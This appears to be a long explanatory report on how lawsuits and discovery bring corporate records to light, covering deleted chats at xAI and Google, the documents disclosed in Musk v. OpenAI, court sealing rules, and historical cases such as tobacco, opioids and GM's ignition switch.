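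Disappearing messages are hard to pursue, as xAI's answers to OpenAI show. By OpenAI's account, it asked xAI and X in November 2025 to admit that executives had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. The two companies first objected that the question was irrelevant, then denied the claim on 31 December, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI argued that nobody could be aware of messages that no longer existed, and asked the judge to treat the answer as an admission and to forbid further deletion.

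It is unclear when xAI's duty to preserve messages began. OpenAI suggested June 2024, when Apple announced the ChatGPT deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices at his companies. But that threat did not amount to a plan to sue, and Musk did not publicly promise legal action until August 2025, two weeks before filing. A plaintiff usually knows before anyone else that a lawsuit is coming, so the duty probably began some time before that promise. If xAI decided to sue only after the former finance chief left in July, many of the messages he described may have been deleted without breaching its duty in the Apple case, even if the older lawsuit required xAI to keep some of them.

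No court appears to have publicly found that xAI destroyed evidence. Judge Ray's later order for Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails gave OpenAI another source of his business communications, but emails cannot replace conversations on Signal.

### Google's deleted chats

Courts have already had to decide how to treat deleted chats in several cases involving Google. For years, Google's internal chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. When Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, and others sued over Google's app store, Google sent hold notices to hundreds of employees but let each of them decide which chats to keep, and many kept none.

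Judge James Donato held hearings in San Francisco on Google's deletion of chats. In March 2023 he found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and had intended to keep them from its opponents, and he ordered it to pay costs. At the trial that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. They found for Epic on every claim, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. It is unclear how much the instruction contributed to the verdict, because the jury had plenty of other evidence.

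The US government's case against Google over its search engine involved the same chat program. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled that Google had broken antitrust law but declined to penalise it for deleting chats, because a penalty would not have changed his conclusions. He warned that a company that relies on its employees to identify and preserve evidence does so at its own peril, and that Google might not be so lucky next time. In the government's other case, over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema also criticised the deletions in 2025 but found no need to decide on sanctions.

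The judges' different situations help explain why their rulings differ. Donato had a jury that would hear nothing about the chats unless he raised them, while Mehta was deciding the facts himself and already had enough evidence to rule against Google. One odd result is that a company may escape a penalty for deleting its chats if its opponent can win without them. The penalty matters most when the opponent needs the missing chats to win, but the judge then has little evidence from which to infer that anyone was hiding something.

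A plaintiff alleging secret misuse of an AI model would probably be in the second position. Google's practice was also easy to prove because it was a company-wide default with written notices about it. An executive's deletion of a single conversation would be harder to prove because there would be no written policy to show a judge.

### How a court learns what a company has

A judge cannot search a company's systems directly. In the dispute over ChatGPT's logs, Wang relied on letters from OpenAI's lawyers and five declarations by one employee. A court learns that such statements are wrong only when something contradicts them, and the contradiction often comes from a person. Epic's side noticed that Google's documents contained strangely few chats and asked why. OpenAI learned about xAI's habits from an executive who had changed sides. In a 2026 case about the Federal Emergency Management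 Agency (FEMA), a witness revealed under questioning that his personal phone had held nearly 30 FEMA-related Signal groups. He had deleted the messages a few days earlier, according to a ruling on FindLaw.

An opponent who suspects that records are missing can check the company's logs against a cloud provider's bills, look for messages on the other person's phone, or ask for a forensic image, which may show that somebody ran a wiping program. The opponent can also compare figures the company has given at different times, as the publishers did with Monaco's statement about 20 million records and the set of 78 million.

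These checks work best on large or regular deletions. Billions of missing conversations show up in the totals, but 200 sessions deleted by one person from an archive of that size would not. Detecting the smaller deletion would require a separate record for comparison, such as a list of logins or a copy of the logs that the person could not edit. A court can use such a copy only if the company was already making one.

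Judges could also rely less on the company's own description. Federal rules allow a judge to appoint a neutral expert or a special master, an outsider who handles part of a case for the court. Either could interview engineers, inspect the databases and report which records exist, without passing their contents to the other side. The cost would be small compared with what OpenAI says it has spent on discovery. Wang could have appointed an expert in 2025 to find out whether the Giraffe tools could search the logs, before the parties spent eight months arguing about a sample.

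A neutral expert would still need someone to tell them where to look. OpenAI's engineers had no obvious personal reason to hide Giraffe from an expert who asked about it, but a senior insider hiding his own use of a model would have a strong reason to leave that system off the list. The expert could then discover the omission only from a colleague who knew about it or from a record the insider had overlooked.

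## The internal documents disclosed in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has probably made public more private correspondence from the leaders of an AI developer than any other case. Musk needed less help than most plaintiffs to find evidence because he had co-founded OpenAI, served on its board until February 2018, and already had years of emails from the people he later sued.

### Musk's claims

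OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and filed a new one in federal court that August, officially named *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI responds that Musk himself wanted a for-profit company, left when he could not control it, and sued to help xAI.

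In January 2026 District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent four claims to trial: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, as listed in MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). In the charitable trust claim, Musk alleged that he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and that OpenAI's leaders had used it for something else. He dropped the fraud claims shortly before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman lose his seat on its board.

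These claims determined which records were relevant. What OpenAI's leaders had intended in 2017 was central. How their staff used the company's models was not at issue, and Gonzalez Rogers also kept the question of whether AI threatens human survival out of the trial.

### Whose records Musk pursued

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It reinstated him five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Musk, whose suit concerned promises from 2017, requested documents about these events, and in July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce them. Eslinger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, reports that Hixson thought them relevant to the charitable trust and fraud claims. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025)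 connects the request to Musk's further allegation that Altman and Brockman had conflicts of interest.

The same month, a magistrate judge made Musk responsible for producing his own business emails from all the companies where he is a senior executive, according to Mealey's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025).

Musk's team tried 11 times to serve a subpoena in person on Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive. Eslinger (2025) reports in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* that Hixson eventually let them send it by Federal Express.

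The longest dispute with a former insider was over the "Brockman memo". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman and left the company in May 2024. When Musk's lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025, they learned that he had written a memo criticising Brockman and that a copy still existed. Until then, outsiders knew only that the memo was self-deleting. Hixson ruled that Musk therefore had no reason to ask for it earlier, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). He ordered Sutskever to produce it and to testify again about his financial stake in OpenAI. Musk's lawyers argued that the stake might bias his testimony, and Hixson rejected Sutskever's objection that his finances were private, according to The Logic.

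Sutskever did not hand over the memo immediately, and Musk asked for contempt proceedings. Hixson denied the request because his order had set no firm deadline, then gave Sutskever until 5 November, according to CTech. On 31 October Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order. She noted that OpenAI's board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

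The dispute over the memo took a month from the deposition to the district judge's ruling, far less time than the publishers needed to obtain ChatGPT's logs. Musk had learned of the memo by questioning a witness under oath, and he wanted only that document from one person, so producing it would be little burden. The memo's text appears not to have been published.

### The Ninth Circuit's test for sealing

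The public could not immediately read the documents Musk's lawyers obtained through discovery. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper had no constitutional right to publish what it had learned through discovery under a protective order. The public's right to read a document begins when a party files it with the court.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, applies two tests to requests to seal court records. A party that wants to seal material attached to a minor filing, such as a motion to compel, need only show good cause. If the filing is more than tangentially related to the merits, the party must show "compelling reasons" that outweigh the public's interest in access. Under *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), a genuine trade secret can meet this stricter test, but the risk of embarrassment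 or further lawsuits is not enough by itself.

Judges in northern California take the stricter test seriously. One refused to let Meta black out parts of a summary judgment motion about its rules on sexual content because the company made only vague claims of competitive harm, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2024). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied a request to seal X's material in a dispute with the data firm Bright Data because X had offered no support for the request. A judge also applied the stricter test to a complaint and an emergency motion from a plaintiff who said the defendants would probably destroy evidence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). This could affect someone who wants to take legal action against an AI company insider without warning, because fear of tipping off the insider doesn't automatically keep a filing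 secret.

People outside a lawsuit can ask the court to unseal its records. Jacob Silverman, a technology journalist, asked to join a case against X solely to unseal a statement about who owned the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted his request in its *Order Granting Motion to Intervene and Unseal Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2024). Silverman made the same argument in another case in his *McMillian v. X Corp. Motion to intervene and unseal* (2024).

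If a plaintiff filed transcripts of an unreleased model, the company could probably persuade a judge to redact technical details that would help a competitor or an attacker, but it would struggle to hide that an executive had used the model against a rival. The test would never have applied to most of Musk's evidence, however, if he had settled before anyone filed for summary judgment.

### The January 2026 unsealing and the trial

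In early January 2026, while OpenAI's motion for summary judgment was pending, the court unsealed thousands of pages. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists the partial depositions they contained, including 2025 testimony from Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two of the directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

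More documents became public at the trial, which opened on 27 April. Lawyers may not show jurors an exhibit until the judge admits it or both sides agree it is admissible. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required them to release each day's admitted exhibits to the public by 3 p.m., so journalists could check testimony against the documents the same day.

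*Calif. District OKs Civil Court Audio Feeds Including Musk Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the court also changed its rules to let judges stream audio, but not video, of civil jury trials. The stream began on 4 May, after Musk had finished testifying but in time for Brockman's testimony. But Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* reports that Gonzalez Rogers closed one pretrial hearing to the public without giving a reason.

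### Who would control the technology

The most revealing emails about power date from 2017, when the other founders were negotiating with Musk over a new for-profit company. That August, Brockman and Sutskever met Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board. Field quotes the notes Zilis sent Musk afterwards in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The two men's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they meant a system at least as capable as a human. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should start their own company.

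A shareholding plan from September gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Musk also wanted to appoint four directors, while the other three would have had one seat each. Brockman and Sutskever then wrote to him that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but they feared he would change his mind once the company was close to succeeding. They said that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". In the same email, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive. Musk ended the talks and stopped his funding until they committed to staying.

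OpenAI treats these exchanges as evidence that Musk left because he could not have control. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Musk's emails also support a milder reading. He wrote that he would have control at first but that "this will change quickly", with a board that would grow to 12 members or more. He may have meant it, but the others had no way to hold him to it, which is presumably why they wanted an ironclad agreement.

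The documents show that, years before ChatGPT, people running a leading AI developer privately considered that one of them might use the technology to rule over everyone else. They are not evidence that anyone misused a model.

Altman also proposed early checks on the technology. In June 2015 he suggested that five people, including Musk and himself, should decide how to use it in unclear cases. That October he described a safety board as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before such a release. Such a rule would not stop an executive from secretly using an unreleased model.

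### Brockman's journal

OpenAI had to produce parts of Brockman's private journal. Musk's lawyers relied mainly on an entry from 6 November 2017, about six weeks after the talks with Musk collapsed. At the time, Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to promise Musk that they would stay with the nonprofit.

Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to conceal his plans. OpenAI says he was explaining why they should not make that commitment, and that they never made it.

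OpenAI's reading of that sentence is better, since Brockman was rejecting a statement because it might prove false. But Musk had other evidence of what they told him, a September email in which Zilis wrote that Brockman wanted to "continue with the non-profit structure". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Gonzalez Rogers cited both documents when she sent the case to trial. Brockman might have changed his mind in the two months between them, and a judge could reasonably ask jurors to decide.

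The fuller extracts that OpenAI published make some of Musk's other quotations look selective. His filing quotes Brockman's prediction that Musk would correctly say they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit, but omits the last three words of the sentence, "just without him". Those words suggest that Musk already knew about the for-profit plan and that the secret was his exclusion from it. According to the filing, Musk also insisted that OpenAI stay an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", but the notes of that call record him asking how to move from a nonprofit to a company of that kind.

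Other passages are harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called the idea "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk says OpenAI later did this. OpenAI says Brockman's scruples are why he and Sutskever neither accepted Musk's terms nor removed him from the board. Brockman testified similarly at the trial, saying that removing Musk felt right for the mission but wrong personally, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered it live. But the text OpenAI published for context also includes Brockman's admission that "the true answer is that we want him out".

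During the trial, The Next Web reported that Brockman's journal entries called the nonprofit mission "a lie", although he had used the words about a promise he was declining to make. It also reported entries in which he aspired to $1 billion, which are better evidence for Musk's claim that money mattered. Readers cannot settle the argument themselves because OpenAI's extracts also contain cuts.

Brockman's journal was valuable to Musk because it recorded Brockman's private thoughts. An executive who thinks through a plan with an AI model leaves a similar record if the company keeps the transcript.

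### The board's removal of Altman

Sutskever's deposition became public at the start of November 2025 and gave the fullest inside account of Altman's firing up to then. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the board's independent directors, separate from the memo about Brockman. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions disappear.

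The memo is stronger evidence of what the directors were told than of the truth of its accusations. Sutskever said that most of its screenshots came from Murati, and acknowledged relying on accounts he had not checked firsthand. Heath reports that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman. Musk's lawyers wanted the figure because his stake might have made him reluctant to criticise the company. The stake also means that he put his own fortune at considerable risk by voting to remove Altman.

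Other directors had complained that they lacked information. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If directors did not know about the launch of the company's most public product, they would have been unlikely to notice a secret project.

OpenAI prefers the conclusion of WilmerHale, the law firm it hired to investigate. In March 2024 the company said the firm had attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, and had found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders cannot compare the firm's evidence with Sutskever's.

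Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's 2023 ouster. They used testimony from people involved in it to portray him as untrustworthy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Nears an Ego-Driven End*. The tactic makes sense when a case depends on whom the jury believes, but misleading his board in 2023 would not prove that Altman broke his word to Musk in 2017. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no smoking-gun document after two weeks of testimony.

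### How long the public waited

The emails about control were already public when the trial began because Musk had attached them to his amended complaint in November 2024. The table gives the earliest date each item is known to have been public, so the texts between Musk and Zilis may have become public slightly earlier than listed.

| Document | Written | Public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan for an AI lab and its governance | June 2015 | November 2024 | 9 years 5 months |
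| Brockman and Sutskever's email about "absolute control" | September 2017 | November 2024 | 7 years 2 months |
| Brockman's journal entry | November 2017 | January 2026 | 8 years 2 months |
| Texts in which Zilis offers to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" to Musk | February 2018 | April 2026 | 8 years 2 months |
| Sutskever's memo about Altman, as described in his deposition | Autumn 2023 | November 2025 | About 2 years |
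| Musk's text to Brockman about a settlement | April 2026 | May 2026 | 8 days |

Brockman's entry was already more than six years old when Musk first sued, so most of the delay came before any court was involved. The federal case then took another 17 months to make the entry public, even though Musk had unusually good lawyers and a judge who moved faster than average.

The last row is an exchange from two days before the trial, when Musk asked Brockman about settling. Brockman suggested that Musk drop his claims against the individual defendants, and Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's side disclosed the exchange in a public court filing, but the jury could not see it because Gonzalez Rogers ruled that settlement talks were inadmissible.

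### From Musk's case to the copyright case

Other people suing OpenAI could ask for Brockman's journal once the public record revealed that it existed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) notes that the journal came to light in Musk's case. Judge Wang ruled in favour of the copyright plaintiffs in March 2026, about two months after the unsealing, and Bloomberg Law reports that the order covered portions of the journal.

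In May, OpenAI also had to give the authors and news organisations the testimony of three of its executives from Musk's case (Weld, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*). The plaintiffs presumably hoped to learn more about OpenAI's commercial motives, which can count against a fair use defence.

A protective order would normally forbid Musk's lawyers from sharing confidential material, so the copyright plaintiffs had to request it from OpenAI and persuade their own judge that it was relevant. But they knew exactly what to request, and OpenAI could hardly object to the burden of producing records it had already collected for Musk's case. A plaintiff in a later case about misuse of a model might benefit in the same way from an earlier lawsuit on a different subject.

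### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial, a nine-member jury deliberated for less than two hours and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory because the remaining claims were for a judge to decide. Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its verdict and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, as quoted by Michigan Public (2026).

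The jury answered only the question of the time limit on its verdict form (The Decoder, 2026) and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk lost, but no court has ruled on what the journal and the emails prove. Musk's description of the result as a "calendar technicality" and OpenAI's description of it as a rejection of baseless claims are therefore both incomplete.

Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years, which for a suit filed in August 2024 reaches back to about August 2021. The jury saw plenty of evidence in the exhibits that Musk knew enough to sue before then. Altman had sent him the terms of the new for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His lawyers could argue for a later date by pointing to his October 2022 text to Altman, which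 called Microsoft's planned investment a "bait and switch".

In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing can begin once a person suspects wrongdoing, even without specific facts to prove it. Someone who suspects secret misuse could therefore be running out of time while still knowing too little to satisfy the plausibility rule. The time limit would usually not be a problem for someone with no reason to suspect misuse.

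Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to DW, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult because the time limit was a factual question, and appeals courts rarely disturb a finding of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought that such a ruling could be appealed only in very rare circumstances. No decision appears to have been made by early December, and it is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) concerns xAI's separate suit, not this appeal. OpenAI writes on its website that the court has "affirmed" the verdict, which most likely means that Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, not that an appeals court upheld it.

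### What the exhibits left out

Musk is the world's richest man and owns a competitor of OpenAI. He could pay for nearly two years of federal litigation, and he stood to gain from embarrassing OpenAI even if he lost. This affected which documents people saw, though it does not make them less authentic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts hundreds of pieces of evidence at the trial, while the exhibit numbers run past 1,400. Each side's lawyers chose exhibits that helped their case. Some exhibits also contain gossip. In one 2018 email, Zilis passed on a rumour about the head of Google DeepMind, a rival AI company, who was not in court to answer it.

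The records are overwhelmingly about governance and money. Field's list of 44 exhibits from the first two releases, on 29 and 30 April, includes emails, text messages, corporate papers, social media posts, a news article and a photograph of a supercomputer arriving. None is an internal usage record, and no such record appears in coverage of the January unsealing or the later weeks of the trial.

Musk's claims gave him little reason to ask for such records, and OpenAI would have had a good objection if he had. The trial came closest to the subject on 30 April, when OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had trained its Grok models on the output of OpenAI's models. Musk called this a general practice among AI companies and, when pressed on whether that meant yes, answered, "Partly."

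## Evidence on whether lawsuits expose and change company conduct

Musk's lawsuit made the private records of OpenAI's leaders public before he lost the case. Some legal scholars think this kind of disclosure can matter more than a verdict, because companies may behave better if they expect strangers to read their files. There is good evidence that lawsuits uncover hidden facts, but the evidence that companies then change is more mixed, and in the largest cases the facts came out decades late.

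### The argument for discovery as oversight

Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that courts can protect the public from dangerous products better than regulators, contrary to a common assumption, when a manufacturer hides the information needed to judge a product's safety. A lawsuit is then sometimes the only thing that makes the product safer. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, explains why a plaintiff's lawyer might succeed where an official fails. The official may lack the authority or motivation to press for documents, while the lawyer profits from winning and can ask a judge to punish a company that withholds them.

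In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) compares discovery with the subpoena power of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Congress leaves much of the enforcement of antitrust, employment and civil rights law to private plaintiffs, and Zambrano thinks they need investigative powers similar to an agency's. He therefore argues that judges should weigh what a request might do for the public, not only what the case is worth to the parties. He limits the argument to laws that depend on private enforcement. It would only partly apply to a suit over a break-in by an AI company insider, because victims can sue under the federal computer crime law but prosecutors are its main enforcers.

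Lawsuits can also affect a company's reputation. When bad news breaks, customers and investors react with little information. Shapira (2016) argues in *Reputation Through Litigation* that a court case helps them reassess by revealing what managers knew, when they knew it, and whether the problem was an isolated mistake. A case can do this even if it settles. Shapira later examined 20 years of Pulitzer Prize-winning investigations and found that legal sources, such as court documents, were the key source for more than half.

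A lawsuit works as oversight only if a record of the misconduct survives and the plaintiff gets far enough in the case to obtain it. The record must then reach people who can act on it, such as directors, regulators, customers or other plaintiffs. Finally, those people must act, or other companies must improve because they fear the same exposure.

The last step, deterrence, is the hardest to measure. Zambrano accepts that nobody can readily isolate how much discovery deters misconduct, and that the cost of lawsuits may account for some of the deterrence. Discovery also deters wrongdoers only if they expect to be exposed, and an executive who can delete the logs of his own AI use may not expect that.

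A shareholder suit against Disney over a huge severance payment to Michael Ovitz, its president for little more than a year, illustrates the difficulty. Disney's directors won in 2005, but the case produced more than 9,000 pages of transcripts and business records. Zambrano credits the case with pushing the board to replace the chief executive and reform how it ran the company. Shapira noticed that the judge most harshly criticized six people who had all left Disney or were leaving. Blaming them helped the company present itself as reformed, and within weeks the press was praising it as a model. An AI company could likewise blame an insider for misuse. That would be fair, but it would also spare the board from explaining why nobody had stopped the misuse.

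### Tobacco

In January 1954 the main American cigarette makers published a newspaper advertisement promising to help investigate whether smoking was harmful. For the next four decades they publicly disputed that it caused cancer, although their scientists and lawyers often privately accepted that it was dangerous and addictive. Smokers began suing in 1954, and for about 40 years the companies paid none of them damages.

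In 1994 a former paralegal leaked several thousand pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. That August the state of Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry. Their lawyers demanded vast numbers of the companies' internal files, along with the indexes the companies' own lawyers used to search them. The companies claimed privilege over many documents, and the judge ordered them to release about 39,000 of these, largely under the crime-fraud exception.

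The companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury began deliberating. They agreed to pay more than $6 billion and keep the documents open to the public. In November, 46 other states settled for about $206 billion over 25 years, and their agreement also required the companies to put documents online. Zambrano reports that the Minnesota collection has more than 35 million pages and that later plaintiffs used it to build their own cases at much lower cost.

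The public therefore waited 44 years from the advertisement to the release of the files. The settlements banned billboards and cartoon characters and closed the industry's main lobbying and research bodies. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on the documents when she found that the largest companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving smokers. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009. In government surveys, the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2019.

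Higher cigarette prices probably did more to reduce smoking than the release of tobacco companies' internal documents did. Taxes and indoor smoking bans also helped, and some teenagers switched to vaping. But the companies raised prices partly to pay for the settlements, and they would have been less willing to settle if the documents had stayed secret.

### Opioids

The opioid cases are less encouraging, because a conviction and about $600 million in penalties did not make Purdue Pharma obey the law. Purdue launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and its sales staff told doctors that the drug was less prone to abuse than other opioids. In 2007, after a federal criminal investigation, a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading marketing. In 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to crimes it had committed over the decade after the first plea.

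State lawsuits could have revealed the details much earlier. Kentucky sued Purdue in 2007 and settled for $24 million in December 2015. The court file stayed sealed, and the state agreed to destroy its copies of some 17 million pages. The health news site STAT went to court to open the file, which included testimony by Richard Sackler, a former Purdue president and member of the family that owned the company. His testimony leaked in February 2019, but the courts did not release the file until that August.

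The University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University opened an opioid archive in 2021, 25 years after OxyContin's launch. A bankruptcy plan that a judge approved in November 2025 requires Purdue to release more than 30 million further documents. These collections will help historians and legislators, but they cannot explain the fall in opioid prescribing. Prescriptions in the United States peaked in 2012 and had fallen by more than 40% by 2020, before the archive opened. By then, most people who died of an opioid overdose had taken illegally made fentanyl.

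### What organisations learn from suits against them

An organisation's leaders can also learn things from lawsuits that their own staff have not told them. Schwartz became interested in this as a civil rights lawyer in New York. In a 2023 interview carried by Michigan Public, she recalled meeting corrections officers who had no idea how often they had been sued. She later examined 26 law enforcement agencies in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* and found that officials rarely had useful information about suits against their officers. A city typically paid any settlement, and the police department did not record who had done what.

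*What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) examined five agencies that did pay attention to lawsuits, in Los Angeles County, Seattle, Portland, Denver and Chicago. The suits gave them a lot of new information. In 2004, Portland's auditor found that between two-thirds and 90% of the claims in lawsuits had never reached the department as complaints from the public. Half of the suits alleged excessive force, compared with 15% of the complaints. In Los Angeles County, a commission reviewed 124 excessive force suits that had ended in the plaintiff's favour and found that the sheriff's department had investigated only 57 of the incidents.

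Discovery also produced better evidence than the departments had collected themselves. An auditor who worked in Portland and then Denver compared litigation files with internal investigations that had not substantiated the same claims. He concluded that some investigations might well have ended differently if investigators had gathered as much evidence.

These agencies started reviewing lawsuits when the complaints arrived, so they did not have to wait for a verdict, which may come several years after the incident. It is less clear how much they improved. The Los Angeles commission was set up after about $32 million in payouts over roughly four years. By 1995 an outside monitor was reporting a steady drop in new suits and in the cost of settling them. That drop could reflect less misconduct or fewer victims finding a lawyer. Portland's auditor received 136 new allegations from legal claims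 in 2009 and opened only seven investigations. Schwartz acknowledges that all these departments still had serious incidents, and does not claim that they had found the best way to regulate police.

Hospitals seem more willing than police departments to learn from lawsuits. Schwartz surveyed more than 400 hospital staff responsible for risk and patient safety and found that most hospitals made some effort to use information from malpractice suits. Unlike most police departments, they had people whose job was to study errors. An AI company with an independent security team would be better placed to learn from a lawsuit than one where the accused executive runs that team.

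A case against General Motors (GM) more closely resembles the problem of a secretive insider. For years some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch without changing the part number, so GM's investigators could not work out why newer cars were safer. The parents of Brooke Melton, a Georgia woman who died in a crash in 2010, sued the company. Their expert took switches apart and found the difference. Their lawyer questioned the engineer under oath in April 2013. The engineer denied authorising the change, but a document with his signature later showed that he had. GM settled with the family confidentially that September and did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014, nearly eight years after the change. A compensation fund eventually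 linked the switch to 124 deaths.

The lawsuit succeeded because the family's expert had physical evidence to compare with the company's records. Someone investigating an insider's use of an AI model would need comparable evidence, such as a rival's server logs.

### Pirated books and social media research

The AI cases so far have revealed how companies obtained training data, and little about how their staff used the models.

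In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued in July 2023 over the books Meta had used to train its Llama models. Discovery produced messages in which staff discussed downloading books from LibGen, the pirate library OpenAI had also used. One engineer wrote in April 2023 that doing this from a corporate laptop "doesn't feel right". According to another document, the team had approval to use LibGen after an escalation to "MZ", presumably Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to keep such material sealed because he thought Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets.

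Meta still won the main argument in June 2025, when Chhabria ruled that its training was fair use, mostly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. He left open a claim that Meta had passed pirated copies to other people while downloading them. The messages were embarrassing, but there is no sign that they changed how Meta trains its models.

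In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, filed in August 2024, much of what the public learned about the company's conduct came from the court's ruling. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 opinion described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, starting in 2021. He found that training on books could be fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

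The settlement cancelled a trial due that December, so Anthropic's executives did not testify before a jury, but Alsup had already published the main facts. More came out in January 2026, when a judge unsealed planning documents about Anthropic's project to buy printed books, scan them and throw them away. The Washington Post reported that one of them included a statement that the company did not want the project to become known.

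Anthropic began buying books in early 2024, several months before the authors sued. Alsup's opinion records that by then the company had become less keen on pirated books for legal reasons. This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit can change an AI company's behaviour, though Anthropic also kept the pirated copies.

In the social media cases, a plaintiffs' brief that became public in November 2025 describes an internal Meta study from 2020 of people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to the brief, participants reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

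The first of these cases to reach a jury was tried in Los Angeles in early 2026. Jurors saw other internal research and heard Zuckerberg testify. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had already settled with the plaintiff on undisclosed terms. On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the plaintiff, a young woman, $6 million in total. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The companies rejected the findings. Meta had introduced restricted Instagram accounts for teenagers in 2024, while many of the suits were pending, but it was also under pressure from legislators and parents.

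| Conduct | Began | Main records public | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers' public denials | 1954 | 1998 | 44 years | Advertising limits, higher prices, later federal regulation |
| Purdue's marketing of OxyContin | 1996 | 2019–2021 | 23–25 years | Large settlements; prescribing was already falling |
| GM's unrecorded switch change | 2006 | 2014 | Nearly 8 years | Recall; GM dismissed 15 employees |
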